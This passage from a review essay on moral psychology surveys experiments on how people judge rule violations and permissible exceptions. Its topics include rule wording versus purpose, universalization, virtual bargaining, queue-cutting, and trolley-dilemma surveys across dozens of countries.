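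The students' own view of a rule's purpose affected how much weight they gave it. When the purpose was good, defeating that purpose raised ratings of violation by about two points on a seven-point scale. When it was bad, the increase was only 0.35, which was not statistically reliable. Breaking only the wording received an average rating of 4.55 whether the purpose was good or bad. This gives Hart some support, since people treated the wording of a wicked rule as binding to some degree without approving of its purpose.

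Moral judgment of a person also influenced verdicts when the person's misconduct had nothing to do with the rule. In the second experiment, 168 students judged stories such as one in which a blind customer brought a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that banned dogs. In one version the customer looked after the dog, and in another the customer had cruelly forced it into an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across this and three similar stories, the average violation rating in wording-only cases was 2.60 when the person was blameless and 4.37 when the person had behaved badly in some unrelated way. Misconduct made no reliable difference in purpose-only cases.

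The students may have given higher violation ratings only because they had no other way to express disapproval. Flanagan and colleagues checked this in a third experiment by asking 213 online participants separate questions about the morality of the act and about the violation. Misconduct still raised violation ratings in wording-only cases, but only from 4.06 to 4.74, well under half the previous increase. The comparison is loose because the participants and the rating questions had also changed, but the smaller increase fits Struchiner and colleagues' finding that people rely more on the wording when they can express their moral opinion separately.

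Two people can therefore agree on a rule's wording, its purpose and the facts, and still reach different verdicts because one of them disapproves more of what the person did. The students' disapproval predicted their verdicts even after the researchers controlled for which version of the story each student had read. But the students rated their disapproval after giving their verdicts, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match.

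### How time pressure changes the verdict

Flanagan and colleagues tested whether people rely first on a rule's wording or on its purpose by showing 359 people short stories about eight well-meant rules. Some participants had to answer within four seconds. The others had to wait at least fifteen seconds and explain their answer in writing.

| What the act did | Said "violation" within four seconds | Said "violation" after a delay |
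|---|---|---|
| Broke the wording and defeated the purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Broke only the wording | 52% | 67% |
| Defeated only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

The effect of the wording is how much more often people saw a violation when an act broke it, averaged over acts that did and did not defeat the purpose. Under time pressure, this was

$$\frac{(0.52 - 0.07) + (0.94 - 0.43)}{2} = 0.48.$$

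After a delay, the effect of the wording was 0.66. The effect of the purpose was 0.39 under time pressure and 0.24 after a delay. Answers that followed only the wording were 41 percentage points more common than answers that followed only the purpose after a delay, but only 9 points more common under time pressure. Participants under time pressure still gave nearly unanimous answers in the clear cases, so they were not simply guessing.

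The evidence is stronger for the wording than for the purpose. In the statistical test that the researchers specified in advance, the effect of wording changed reliably and the effect of purpose did not. A later experiment with 1,204 people produced much the same result. The groups also differed in more than time, because participants in the delayed group saw the story again alongside the question, while those under time pressure had to remember it. Having to write an explanation may also have favoured the wording, because "the sign says no shoes" is easy to defend.

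Even without a time limit, people do not always put the wording first. In a fifth experiment, with 404 participants, Flanagan and colleagues varied how easy a rule's purpose was to guess. A headmaster banned phones in the classroom either to make students pay attention, which is easy to guess, or to reduce envy over expensive accessories, which is harder to guess. Participants rated violations on a scale from 1 to 4.

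| Purpose of the rule | Broke only the wording | Defeated only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to guess | about 3.3 | about 2.6 |
| Easy to guess | about 2.6 | about 2.8 |

Whether the person in the story actually knew the purpose made no difference. Participants seem to have judged her by what she should have realised, and they did not expect her to respect an aim that few people would guess. Two people who hear the same rule may therefore extend it differently because its purpose is obvious to only one of them, for example when the other is a newcomer from another culture. In the later experiment with 1,204 people, however, those who had to wait before answering gave the wording more weight than the purpose even when the purpose was easy to guess. An obvious purpose weakens people's preference for the wording, but the experiments gave conflicting results on whether it leads them to favour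 the purpose instead.

### Fifteen countries

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports the broadest test, a survey experiment in 15 countries. That experiment and two further studies involved 5,794 people in total. *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (Georgetown Law, 2023) describes one of the stories used, in which lawmakers tried to prevent accidents by ordering the punishment of any driver whose breath contained a trace of alcohol. A driver who had used mouthwash containing alcohol violated only the rule's wording, while one who had taken ecstasy violated only its purpose.

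A rule's wording and its purpose both affected people's verdicts on whether an act broke the rule, regardless of nationality. Overall, people relied more on the wording, but how much more varied markedly between countries. Hannikainen attributes this variation to differences in how strongly people's moral opinion of the act influenced their verdict.

A simple model shows how this could produce large differences. Suppose a person's inclination to see a violation is

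$$V = aT + bM,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the act breaks the wording and 0 otherwise, $M$ is how blameworthy she thinks the act is, from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights she gives to each. If she thinks the mouthwash driver blameless and the ecstasy driver fully to blame, she scores them $a$ and $b$, so the gap between them is $a - b$. Now take two countries that both give the wording a weight of 0.6. If people in one give moral opinion a weight of 0.1, the gap is 0.5 and they look strongly literal. If people in the other give it a weight of 0.5, the gap is only 0.1. These weights are invented, but they show that people in two countries could take the wording equally seriously and share the same moral opinions, and still differ over how far those opinions should affect the verdict.

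Some expectations about rules seem to vary less. In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues asked people in 11 countries whether there could be laws that nobody could understand or that applied retroactively. Participants tended to say that such laws could not exist, but also that some did. If people widely expect to know in advance what a law requires, that would help explain why the wording mattered so much in the 15-country survey, though it doesn't settle how to apply a rule to a case like mouthwash.

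The apparent differences between countries in attitudes to rules could partly reflect vocabulary, because the nearest equivalent of "vehicle" in another language may be broader or narrower. The researchers also recruited participants online, which probably left out many people with little schooling. Flanagan and colleagues call for research on whether their own findings hold in small-scale, non-industrial societies.

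### Lawyers and children

Hannikainen's team also found that legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set aside their moral opinion of an act altogether, and so relied more on the wording. In the model, this means their $b$ was closer to zero, and some countries differ from others in the same respect.

Legal training may teach people to keep the two questions apart, or people who already do so may be more likely to become lawyers. A comparison at one point in time can't separate these possibilities. The Irish students are weak evidence for the effect of training, since they had only just begun to study law and their moral opinions still strongly affected their verdicts. A study that followed students through their training could show whether this influence fades.

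The method people use to interpret a rule can also affect their decisions, independently of their expertise. Telling people to follow the plain meaning of a legal text seems to reduce sympathy bias, the tendency to favour whichever party one feels sorry for. If so, lawyers and laypeople may differ partly because they understand their task differently.

People are sensitive to a rule's purpose well before any legal training. In work that Flanagan and colleagues cite, Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw (2019) found that children were more lenient towards rule-breaking when it left the spirit of the rule intact. But this leniency doesn't show that the children thought nobody had broken the rule, since a child may believe that the friend in new shoes broke it and still not want her to get into trouble. Adults also distinguish breaking a rule from deserving blame when they can answer a separate question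 about each.

### Why people might settle on the wording

Hannikainen explains literal reading as a way for people to coordinate. People in a diverse community may disagree about whether an act was wrong, and even about what a rule is for, but they can all read its words. The wording is therefore a focal point, a solution that people can expect one another to choose without discussing it. Struchiner and colleagues trace a related argument to legal philosophers who hold that even people with perfectly good intentions would need clear rules, because they would still disagree about what is good.

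The team tested this with a two-player game. Players had an incentive to give the same verdict as their partner but could not communicate, which made them rely more on the rule's wording. Kevin Tobia, one of the researchers, told Georgetown Law that the text may make it easier to reach a conclusion when people have different views.

The result has another possible explanation. Suppose 60% of people privately think that the mouthwash driver broke the rule and 40% think he didn't. A player in the minority who expects her partner to answer honestly will match him 40% of the time if she is honest too, but 60% of the time if she switches. She should therefore switch to the more popular answer, even if she sees nothing special about the wording. For the same reason, players would move towards the purpose in any case where most people favoured it. To show that the wording itself attracts agreement,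 researchers would have to start with such a case and see whether the incentive still moved players towards the wording.

Flanagan and colleagues' experiment with the headmaster suggests that a rule's purpose could sometimes be a focal point too. When the purpose is easy to guess, people can expect others to have guessed it. Villagers who all know why a rule exists may coordinate on its purpose as easily as strangers in a city coordinate on its wording.

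The coordination account also predicts that people will read rules more literally in countries where they disagree more about morality. The reported cause of the country differences does not test this prediction, because it concerns how strongly each person's moral opinion affects her verdict, not how much people's opinions differ. People in a country could agree closely about morality and still keep their opinions out of legal questions, perhaps because their schools or courts had taught them to. A proper test would measure how much people in each country disagree about how blameworthy the same acts are. With only 15 countries, the correlation between disagreement and literal reading would have to exceed about .51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

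*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on dishonesty. It presents a mathematical model of why people keep categorical rules even when they can see good reasons for exceptions. For example, a sign on an Oxford college lawn asked people to keep off the grass unless they had a good reason. Someone rushing to hospital could cut across, but someone who was merely late for lunch also had a plausible excuse. When observers can't see people's motives, a strict rule forbids some justified exceptions but makes cheating easier to recognise. The model predicts stricter rules where people think others are unreliable.

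The two explanations could both be right, but they have different implications for a country where people agree about morality but distrust one another. The coordination account implies that these people have little need to read rules literally, since they would mostly reach the same verdict anyway, while the idea that literal reading guards against false excuses implies that they have a strong need to. The game only partly supports the coordination account, because the players had a reason to match each other and no reason to fear excuses. Nobody appears to have compared how well measures of trust and moral disagreement predict literal reading.

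### How far park rules resemble moral rules

Almost all of these experiments use rules that a particular person or institution wrote down for a stated reason, but moral rules usually have no official text. "Do not lie", "be honest" and "do not deceive people" state much the same rule but cover different acts. A salesman who misleads a customer about a car by saying only true things follows the wording of "do not lie" but breaks that of "do not deceive people". If two people disagree about whether he broke the rule, one may be following its purpose and the other its wording, or they may have learned it in different words.

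People can also disagree about the purpose of a moral rule. John can explain why he put up his sign, but people who agree that lying is wrong may think so because it damages trust, harms the person deceived or treats her with disrespect. These reasons lead to different conclusions about a comforting lie to a dying man who will never find out. The experimenters removed this source of disagreement by stating a purpose, so people may disagree more about real moral rules than they did in the experiments.

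Another difference is that rules about parks or restaurants often forbid acts that are harmless in themselves. People object to shoes indoors only because of rules and dirty floors, so an experimenter can easily invent a case that breaks the wording but gives people nothing else to disapprove of. This is much harder with "do not kill", because most people already condemn killing. The weight people give to wording in the shoe cases therefore can't be used directly to estimate how strictly they read a rule against killing. The coordination account may also apply less well, since it depends on a shared text.

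The finding about moral opinion is more likely to carry over to moral rules. People let their view of an act affect their verdict even on a rule about dogs in restaurants, where they could have just checked for a dog. Moral rules seldom have a text to check against, and it is harder to separate whether someone broke the rule from whether she did wrong. Yet people can separate the two, as when they say that the paramedic in John's flat broke his rule and was right to do so.

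## Experiments on when a rule may be broken

Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, tested whether people generally distinguish breaking a rule from doing wrong, as they can with the paramedic in John's flat. Most people think it is permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of the train to save five. Other psychologists had attributed this difference to emotion. In two experiments, Nichols and Mallon took most of the emotional force out of the stories and still found a parallel difference, which suggests that people were also applying a rule. In a third experiment, participants distinguished between violating a moral rule and doing something wrong, all things considered.

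Nichols and Mallon propose that the overall judgment depends on rules, emotional responses, and costs and benefits. Two people who agree that somebody broke a rule may therefore disagree about whether breaking it was acceptable. Later experiments added another influence, what the people affected would have agreed to. Philosophers call the view that morality rests on such agreements contractualism. Psychologists have only recently started to study it (Le Pargneux, 2025, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*).

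### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Universalization means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone in a similar position felt free to do it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented case in which this method gives a different answer from judging by existing rules or actual results. Twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. No harm follows if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out by the end of the summer if more than seven do. One man wants to use the hook. No rule forbids it, and he knows nobody else will use it.

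Some participants read that the other nineteen had no interest in catching more fish. Others read that all nineteen wanted to, but had decided against it because they worried about the fish. The man's act has the same effect in both versions, but 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and 44% in the second.

The number of people who would want to do the same matters because universalizing an act doesn't mean imagining that everyone does it. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but few people want to be dentists, so everyone can safely feel free to become one. In the model, a person first estimates how well off people would be if nobody felt free to use the hook, $U(0)$. She then estimates how well off they would be if all $n_i$ interested people used it, $U(n_i)$, and compares the two:

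$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is how strongly the comparison affects her verdict, and $\beta$ is her general leaning against the act. With invented values of $\tau = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, she has an 88% chance of accepting the act if everyone being free to do it would leave people one unit better off, and a 12% chance if it would leave them one unit worse off. Two people who both universalize can disagree if they expect different consequences or have different leanings.

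Participants might have copied the nineteen who held back. To check, the researchers wrote two versions in which all the other holidaymakers refused the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. In one, widespread use of the hook would have destroyed the fish, and 51% of participants accepted the man's act. In the other, no amount of use would have harmed the fish, and 93% accepted the act. Imitation can't explain this difference, since the same number of people held back in both versions.

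Participants also considered more than the man's own losses. In another version, he ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil. The oil would kill the fish if too many people used it, but losing the fish wouldn't hurt his business. Acceptance was still higher when the others had no interest in the oil (71%) than when they did (42%).

To see how individuals reason, the researchers asked 350 people to judge the hook case at six levels of interest. Fifty-five per cent accepted the act every time, 18% rejected it every time, and 27% changed their answer. Among those who changed, acceptance fell mostly where the number of interested people passed the point at which the fish would suffer. When the researchers moved that point, the drop in acceptance shifted to match.

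The model fitted these people better when it used another group's estimates of the damage instead of an idealised curve. Its Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, was 609 rather than 621. Both versions had two adjustable parameters, so the data were $e^{(621-609)/2}$, or about 400, times as probable under the better one. But Levine and colleagues fitted the model only to the 27% who changed their answers, so a good fit doesn't mean that most people universalize. They also excluded half of their 700 recruits for failing control questions, so the percentages describe people who accepted some rather artificial premises.

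Children showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Levine and colleagues recruited 191 children aged four to eleven on Boston Common and told them stories. In one, a boy wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Either he is the only child who wants a rock, or all the children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. For the first story they heard, children were more likely to say the action was "okay" if only one child was interested, and the effect did not vary reliably with age. This is evidence against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that such reasoning appears only in adults, typically after philosophical training. However, of the 180 children who judged both kinds of story, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

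### Would the owner have agreed?

The man with the hook had no rule to break, so his case shows how people might arrive at a new one. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) examines an existing rule, that people may not alter someone else's property without permission. It proposes that people decide when to override this rule by virtual bargaining, which means asking whether those affected would have agreed if they could have negotiated.

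In one experiment, 360 participants read a story in which a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. Each participant saw one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or a version in which the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. They then judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Another 100 people said how much money they would want to let someone do each of these things to their own property.

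According to the model, a participant estimates how much the neighbour would want and compares it with the stranger's offer. If Hank could pay the neighbour enough and still gain, the two would have agreed, so Hank may break the rule as long as he pays. Owners would want different amounts, so the model uses one that would satisfy about 90% of them. Other explanations also predict that large offers and minor damage make the act more acceptable, but their predictions differ on what Hank should do with the money.

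| How people might judge Hank | Does a larger offer help? | What should he do with the money? |
|---|---|---|
| By the property rule alone | No | No clear prediction |
| By the total benefit | Yes | Whatever does the most good |
| By his concern for other people | Yes | Help those he cares about, in proportion to their loss |
| By what the neighbour would agree to | Yes | Pay the neighbour for the damage or split the money |

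The log odds of acceptance rose by 0.136 for each unit of the logarithm of the offer and fell by 0.212 for each unit of the logarithm of the compensation people wanted. So if people wanted ten times as much compensation, the offer would have to be $10^{0.212/0.136}$, or about 36, times as large to keep acceptance the same. If people had only compared the two amounts, a tenfold increase would have been enough. People may give harm extra weight, but the design could also have produced this result, because each participant saw all ten kinds of damage and only one offer, which made differences in damage easier to notice.

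When asked how much Hank owed his neighbour, many participants chose half the money. Others chose roughly the cost of the damage, or all the money when it was less than that cost.

A second experiment tested whether people think Hank owes the money to the owner in particular. This time he could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he couldn't contact. He had also read about Carol, whose house someone had repainted by accident. Of 163 participants, 42% said he should accept and pay only Steve, and another 42% said he should refuse. Nobody said he should pay only Carol, and fewer than 2% wanted the money to go to charity, where it would probably have done the most good.

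People also took into account what the owner was like. Participants were more likely to say that Hank should paint the house and share the money when told that his neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree than when told that the neighbour was unreasonable and would probably refuse. The first run, with 145 people, was inconclusive, but a second, with 582, showed a clear difference.

Two people who extend the rule in the same way may therefore still disagree about Hank because they make different factual assumptions about the neighbour. Someone who rejects every offer may think that only actual permission counts, or may assume that the neighbour would be furious. Levine and colleagues suggest telling such people that the neighbour is out of town but would gladly accept the damage for suitable compensation. Those who were judging by what the neighbour would agree to should then change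 their minds, while those who insist on actual permission should not.

### Cutting in line

The stories about Hank are deliberately strange, so that participants can't rely on a verdict they already know. Queues are a more ordinary test. Almost everyone knows the rule that people take turns in the order they arrive, and allows exceptions to it.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 301 people to 25 stories about queues at a deli, a bathroom and an airport. In one story, a customer who has dropped his spoon wants a new one. In another, a diabetic urgently needs sugar. Participants said whether each person could go to the front. They also rated how this would affect the person, various others in the queue and everyone combined, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Their verdicts correlated most strongly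 with their answers to this last question.

The share of participants who accepted an exception varied gradually from story to story, but this doesn't show that individual participants reason in a graded way. Awad and colleagues argue that a simple rule, such as "you may cut in if you don't want the main service", would have produced near-unanimous answers. That holds only if everyone follows the same simple rule. Suppose 30% of people never allow cutting in, 40% allow it for anyone who doesn't want the main service, and 30% allow it only in an emergency. The customer with the spoon would then get 40% approval and the diabetic 30%, even though nobody had weighed one consideration against another.

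Other experiments varied the likely influences more systematically. *When to Make Exceptions* describes one with 403 people that varied how long the person cutting in would delay the queue, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting in defeated the queue's function. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed people a virtual world in which characters queue for water. The researchers simulated what would happen if everyone left the queue, rather than asking participants. Both the simulated result and the actual benefits and harms helped explain people's verdicts.

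White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, asked when people in a queue would agree to a general practice of letting urgent cases through. They used an existing result from game theory. Self-interested people who queue repeatedly can sustain the practice if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{c_L}{c_H-c_L}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

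where $\delta$ is how much they value future queues relative to this one, $c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of waiting for urgent and ordinary cases, and $\alpha$ is the share of people whose case is urgent. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the left side is 9. If waiting is three times as costly for urgent cases, and half of all cases are urgent, the right side is 2, so people would agree. If only one case in twenty is urgent, the right side rises to about 10.5 and the agreement fails, because people would rarely need the favour themselves. A sufficiently serious emergency would still justify letting someone through, because a very large $c_H$ makes the right side small again.

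White and colleagues compared this calculation with a simpler idea, that people who have waited should get the reward. In their stories, children queue for a snack in a classroom. A girl who already has her snack and only wants a napkin doesn't defeat the purpose of the queue by skipping it. A boy who waited his turn and received a bag of half-crushed cookies has done all the waiting for half the reward.

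In the first study, with 48 people, the simple idea predicted average verdicts much better than the calculation did, and the two together did best. On the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, the simple idea scored −12.5, the calculation 0.9, and the two together −21.2. People may therefore judge most queues by what a queue is for, without imagining a negotiation. In a second study, with 200 people, verdicts also depended on how much of the cost a child had borne and how much of the reward the child had received.

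People make exceptions in real queues too. White and colleagues cite field experiments in which Americans usually turned away people who pushed in without a reason but were more willing to let in those who gave a good one. In other experiments, people were more likely to let someone in the more money that person offered.

### Types of people or a mixture of methods

The clearest differences between individuals appear in the hook and Hank experiments. Only about a quarter of participants changed their verdict on the hook as the number of interested people changed, and 59.7% of participants in the first Hank experiment rejected every request they saw. The evidence doesn't support sorting people into fixed types such as universalizers, bargainers and rule-followers.

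One reason is that people can reach the same answer by different methods. A person who always accepts the new hook may be judging by the actual result, or may have noticed that no rule forbids it. A person who always rejects it may be following a rule of her own, or may not believe that one hook is harmless. In a separate group, 14.6% thought even one person's use of the hook would leave people worse off.

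People also change methods to suit the problem. In another of the fishing researchers' experiments, 130 participants read about several kinds of wrongdoing and said which explanations were convincing. They accepted "If everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of answers about cases like overfishing, and "because that harmed someone" in 90% of answers about cases like hitting a person. Since the same people gave both sets of answers, most of them must have accepted both explanations. The experiment tested only whether they recognised these reasons as good ones, so they might not have used them unprompted.

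Even strict rule-followers seem to allow some exceptions. Most participants allowed Hank to damage the property when the stranger threatened to kill his son. Different people judged the threat and the offers of money, so we can't observe anyone changing their mind. But the groups were otherwise similar, so many of those who rejected every sum of money would presumably have allowed the damage if they had judged the threat instead.

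In their queue experiments, White and colleagues found large differences between individuals but modelled only the average. None of these experiments gave the same participants the fishing, property and queue cases. Researchers would have to do that, and preferably repeat the test some months later, to find out whether people have a stable method.

### When people stop relying on the rule

Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) proposed a theory of when people use each method in *Resource-rational contractualism*. According to the theory, the ideal way to settle a moral question is for everyone affected to negotiate, but that usually takes too much time and effort, so people approximate it with easier methods. They follow a rule in familiar cases, and in unusual or important ones they turn to methods that take more effort, such as universalization or virtual bargaining.

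Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, who think AI systems should reason this way too, express the choice as a formula. A person should pick the method $m$ with the highest value of

$$E[B(m) - C(m)],$$

where $B$ is the mutual benefit of the resulting decision and $C$ is the cost of using the method. They measure mutual benefit by multiplying together the gains of everyone affected, so a decision that leaves even one person with no gain scores zero.

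A simplified version shows how two people with the same method can reach different verdicts. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, a wrong answer does harm $L$, and careful thought always finds the right answer but takes effort $c$, measured on the same scale as the harm. Careful thought is then worthwhile when $pL > c$. Let $L$ be 100, and let $c$ be 3 for one person and 8 for another. In a familiar case, where $p$ is 0.01, both follow the rule. In a very strange case, where $p$ is 0.5, both think it through. But in a slightly unusual case, where $p$ is 0.05, the first person thinks it through and may make an exception, while the second follows the rule. They would agree about the case if both thought it through, and they differ only in when they switch from following the rule to thinking. They could also switch at different points because one of them finds the case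 more unusual or sees more at stake.

There is some evidence for switching. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that more people departed from a general rule and used a more demanding method when the stakes were higher. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have begun to develop the idea into a probabilistic model. But higher stakes could change people's verdicts without changing their method, because someone who always weighs the rule against the consequences will break it more often when the consequences are larger. Measuring effort, for example by how long people take to answer, would help separate the two explanations.

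Two other findings fit the theory less well. Awad and colleagues asked half of their participants to rate the consequences before giving any verdicts, and this made no reliable difference in any of the 25 stories. If people normally avoid the effort of thinking about consequences, making them do so should have changed some of their verdicts. The researchers suggest that people had already considered the consequences without prompting, but in that case the rule was not saving them much effort. In experiments by Flanagan and colleagues, time pressure weakened the influence of a rule's wording, whereas the theory might predict that people in a hurry would follow the wording more closely. This evidence is only indirect, because those participants were judging whether someone had broken a rule, not whether it was acceptable to break it.

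The theory also has to explain how people know when to switch. If they had to work out the ideal answer to check whether the rule was reliable, the rule would save them no effort. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their paper on Hank and suggest that the strangeness of a case may prompt people to switch. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use. Mallon and Nichols, in *Dual processes and moral rules*, question the assumption that conscious moral reasoning always takes a lot of effort, since people can consciously apply a rule they know. If they are right, researchers can't treat slow, conscious thought as a sign that someone has stopped relying on rules.

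### Whether the results hold outside the United States

None of the experiments on hooks, houses or queues compared one country with another, so they provide little evidence about differences between cultures. Most of the adults came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. White and colleagues describe their samples as American, and in the experiments about the reasonable neighbour at least 98% of participants had English as a primary language. The children were from Boston. The research is no longer confined to American universities, since Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, at the University of Warwick in England, studied virtual bargaining in five online experiments with 3,636 people.

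Levine and colleagues limit their claim about virtual bargaining to their participants' culture. They suggest that people in low-trust societies may insist on the letter of a rule even when those affected would agree to an exception, much as the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* predicts. Le Pargneux describes the economist Ken Binmore's alternative view that the deep structure of fairness norms is universal but culture determines how people compare one person's gains with another's. People everywhere might then imagine a negotiation but expect different outcomes depending on their culture.

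The story about Hank could help test both ideas, because it lets researchers measure the compensation people would want separately from their verdicts. If people in two countries would want the same compensation but one group rejected more of the offers, the groups would differ in how readily they let an imagined agreement override a rule. If differences in compensation fully explained the differences in verdicts, the groups would be extending the rule in the same way but disagreeing about what the damage was worth.

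## Surveys of life-and-death dilemmas across countries

Researchers have compared far more countries using sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. Every culture forbids at least some kinds of killing, so researchers can use these dilemmas to compare how people around the world extend a familiar rule to unusual cases.

### Three ways to stop a boxcar

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used three versions of the trolley problem. In each, an empty runaway boxcar is rolling towards five people, and participants say what a man should do. In Switch, he can divert the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because hitting one person on the way stops it. In Footbridge, he is on a bridge beside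 a large person, whom he can push onto the track to slow the boxcar before it reaches the five.

In every case the man saves five people and one person dies. The death is a side effect in Switch, where the five would survive even if the side track were empty, but a means in Footbridge, where only someone's body can stop the boxcar. Footbridge also requires personal force, since the man kills with his own muscles. Loop removes the personal force but still relies on a body to stop the boxcar, although many people find it hard to decide whether the man intends that death or only foresees it.

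Someone who accepts "do not kill" could extend it to these cases in at least four ways.

| How a person might read "do not kill" | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never do anything that kills | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Never use a death as a means | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Never kill with your own force | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Keep deaths as few as possible | allowed | allowed | allowed |

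The top three readings are all act-based and differ only in scope. Someone who follows the bottom one is arguably weighing costs and benefits rather than applying the rule, but would give the same answers either way.

### The same order in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues put the three cases on a popular website, in ten languages, and analysed the answers of 70,000 people from countries where at least 200 visitors judged all three. On average across countries, 81% of participants endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project compared Switch with Loop in 19 countries and found a reliable difference in only 11, but its samples were much smaller.

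If everyone followed one of the four readings in the table, these averages would mean that 19% of people never do anything that kills, 9% refuse only to use a death as a means, 21% refuse only to kill with their own force, and 51% minimise deaths. But a country with shares of 60%, 10%, 10% and 20% would produce the same order, with acceptance of 40% in Switch, 30% in Loop and 20% in Footbridge. So countries can share this order even if their typical residents read the rule differently. The order only requires that more people permit the switch but forbid the push than the reverse.

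Many participants judged the two cases the same way. In the average country, between 30% and 49% accepted the sacrifice in Switch but rejected it in Footbridge. The lower bound is the gap between the average acceptance rates for the two cases, and the upper bound is the share who rejected Footbridge. The shared order therefore comes from a large minority, while everyone else accepted both sacrifices, rejected both, or accepted only the push.

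Awad and colleagues think that such a widespread order should be explained by basic cognitive processes instead of cultural norms. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, point out that Awad and colleagues offer no direct evidence for this. Every society also has to restrain violence among its members, so every society might teach people to be especially wary of pushing someone to their death, and a universal norm of this kind would produce the same order as a universal feature of the mind.

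### Relational mobility

The overall level of acceptance varied much more across countries than the order did. Americans accepted sacrifice far more often than Chinese or Japanese participants, as earlier studies had found. But the United States is among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones, so studies that compare only these countries probably exaggerate the difference between East and West.

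To explain the variation, Awad and colleagues focused on relational mobility, which San Martin (2019) defines as the degree to which people in a social setting believe they can form and end relationships. In a big city, people can often replace an acquaintance with few social consequences. Where relational mobility is low, people keep the same friends for life and have few chances to make new ones, so they have more to lose by alienating anyone.

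In Western experiments, people who endorse sacrificing one person to save several seem less trustworthy to others, who are less likely to choose them as partners. Awad and colleagues reasoned that this bad impression would do more harm in a society with low relational mobility, so fewer people there should endorse a sacrifice. In the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with acceptance of the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, accounting for about 45%, 31% and 41% of the variation between countries. The correlation remained when the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

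The correlations are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.20 to 0.79. Most of the effect comes from Asian countries, with correlations of 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93, but the reported significance levels imply that there were only six such countries. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that one could have predicted the opposite, because where people can easily change partners, they have to compete to be chosen, which might make seeming trustworthy more important.

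The participants also selected themselves by visiting a website about moral puzzles. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They leaned left and were not very religious. Such a sample may give misleading percentages for any country. For example, the 51% who accepted the push may partly reflect the participants' youth, since other research finds that people born after 1990 accept such sacrifices more often than earlier generations. Self-selection could also distort comparisons between countries if young graduates differ from their compatriots more in some places than in others. It seems less likely to have produced the same order of cases in 42 countries.

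### Personal force and intention

Footbridge adds both personal force and the use of a death as a means, so people may object to either or to the combination. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) separated the two by repeating American experiments from 2009 in 45 countries. In one comparison, someone kills the man on the footbridge either by pushing him with a pole or by using a switch to drop him onto the track. His death is a means in both versions, but only the push takes personal force. Participants rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 9.

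A second experiment used four stories to test whether force matters more when the death is a means than when it is a side effect (an interaction). The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if an effect exists divided by their probability if it doesn't. They decided in advance to treat a factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, one below 1/10 as strong evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. They divided the countries into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters.

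| Cluster | Drop in rating due to force | Extra drop due to force when the death was a means | Bayes factor for the extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.59 | 1.23 | about 150 billion |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| Eastern | 0.85 | none (a rise of 0.11) | 0.6 |

Force reduced acceptance in all three clusters, and did so again in stories about a speedboat and drowning swimmers. The interaction was clear only in the West, but this doesn't show that people elsewhere lack it, because the other samples were small. Bago and colleagues had planned on 1,800 participants per cluster, but the trolley test of the interaction had 2,971 in the Western cluster, 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. They excluded 80.6% of the 27,502 people who finished the survey from the main analysis, most often for already knowing dilemmas of this kind.

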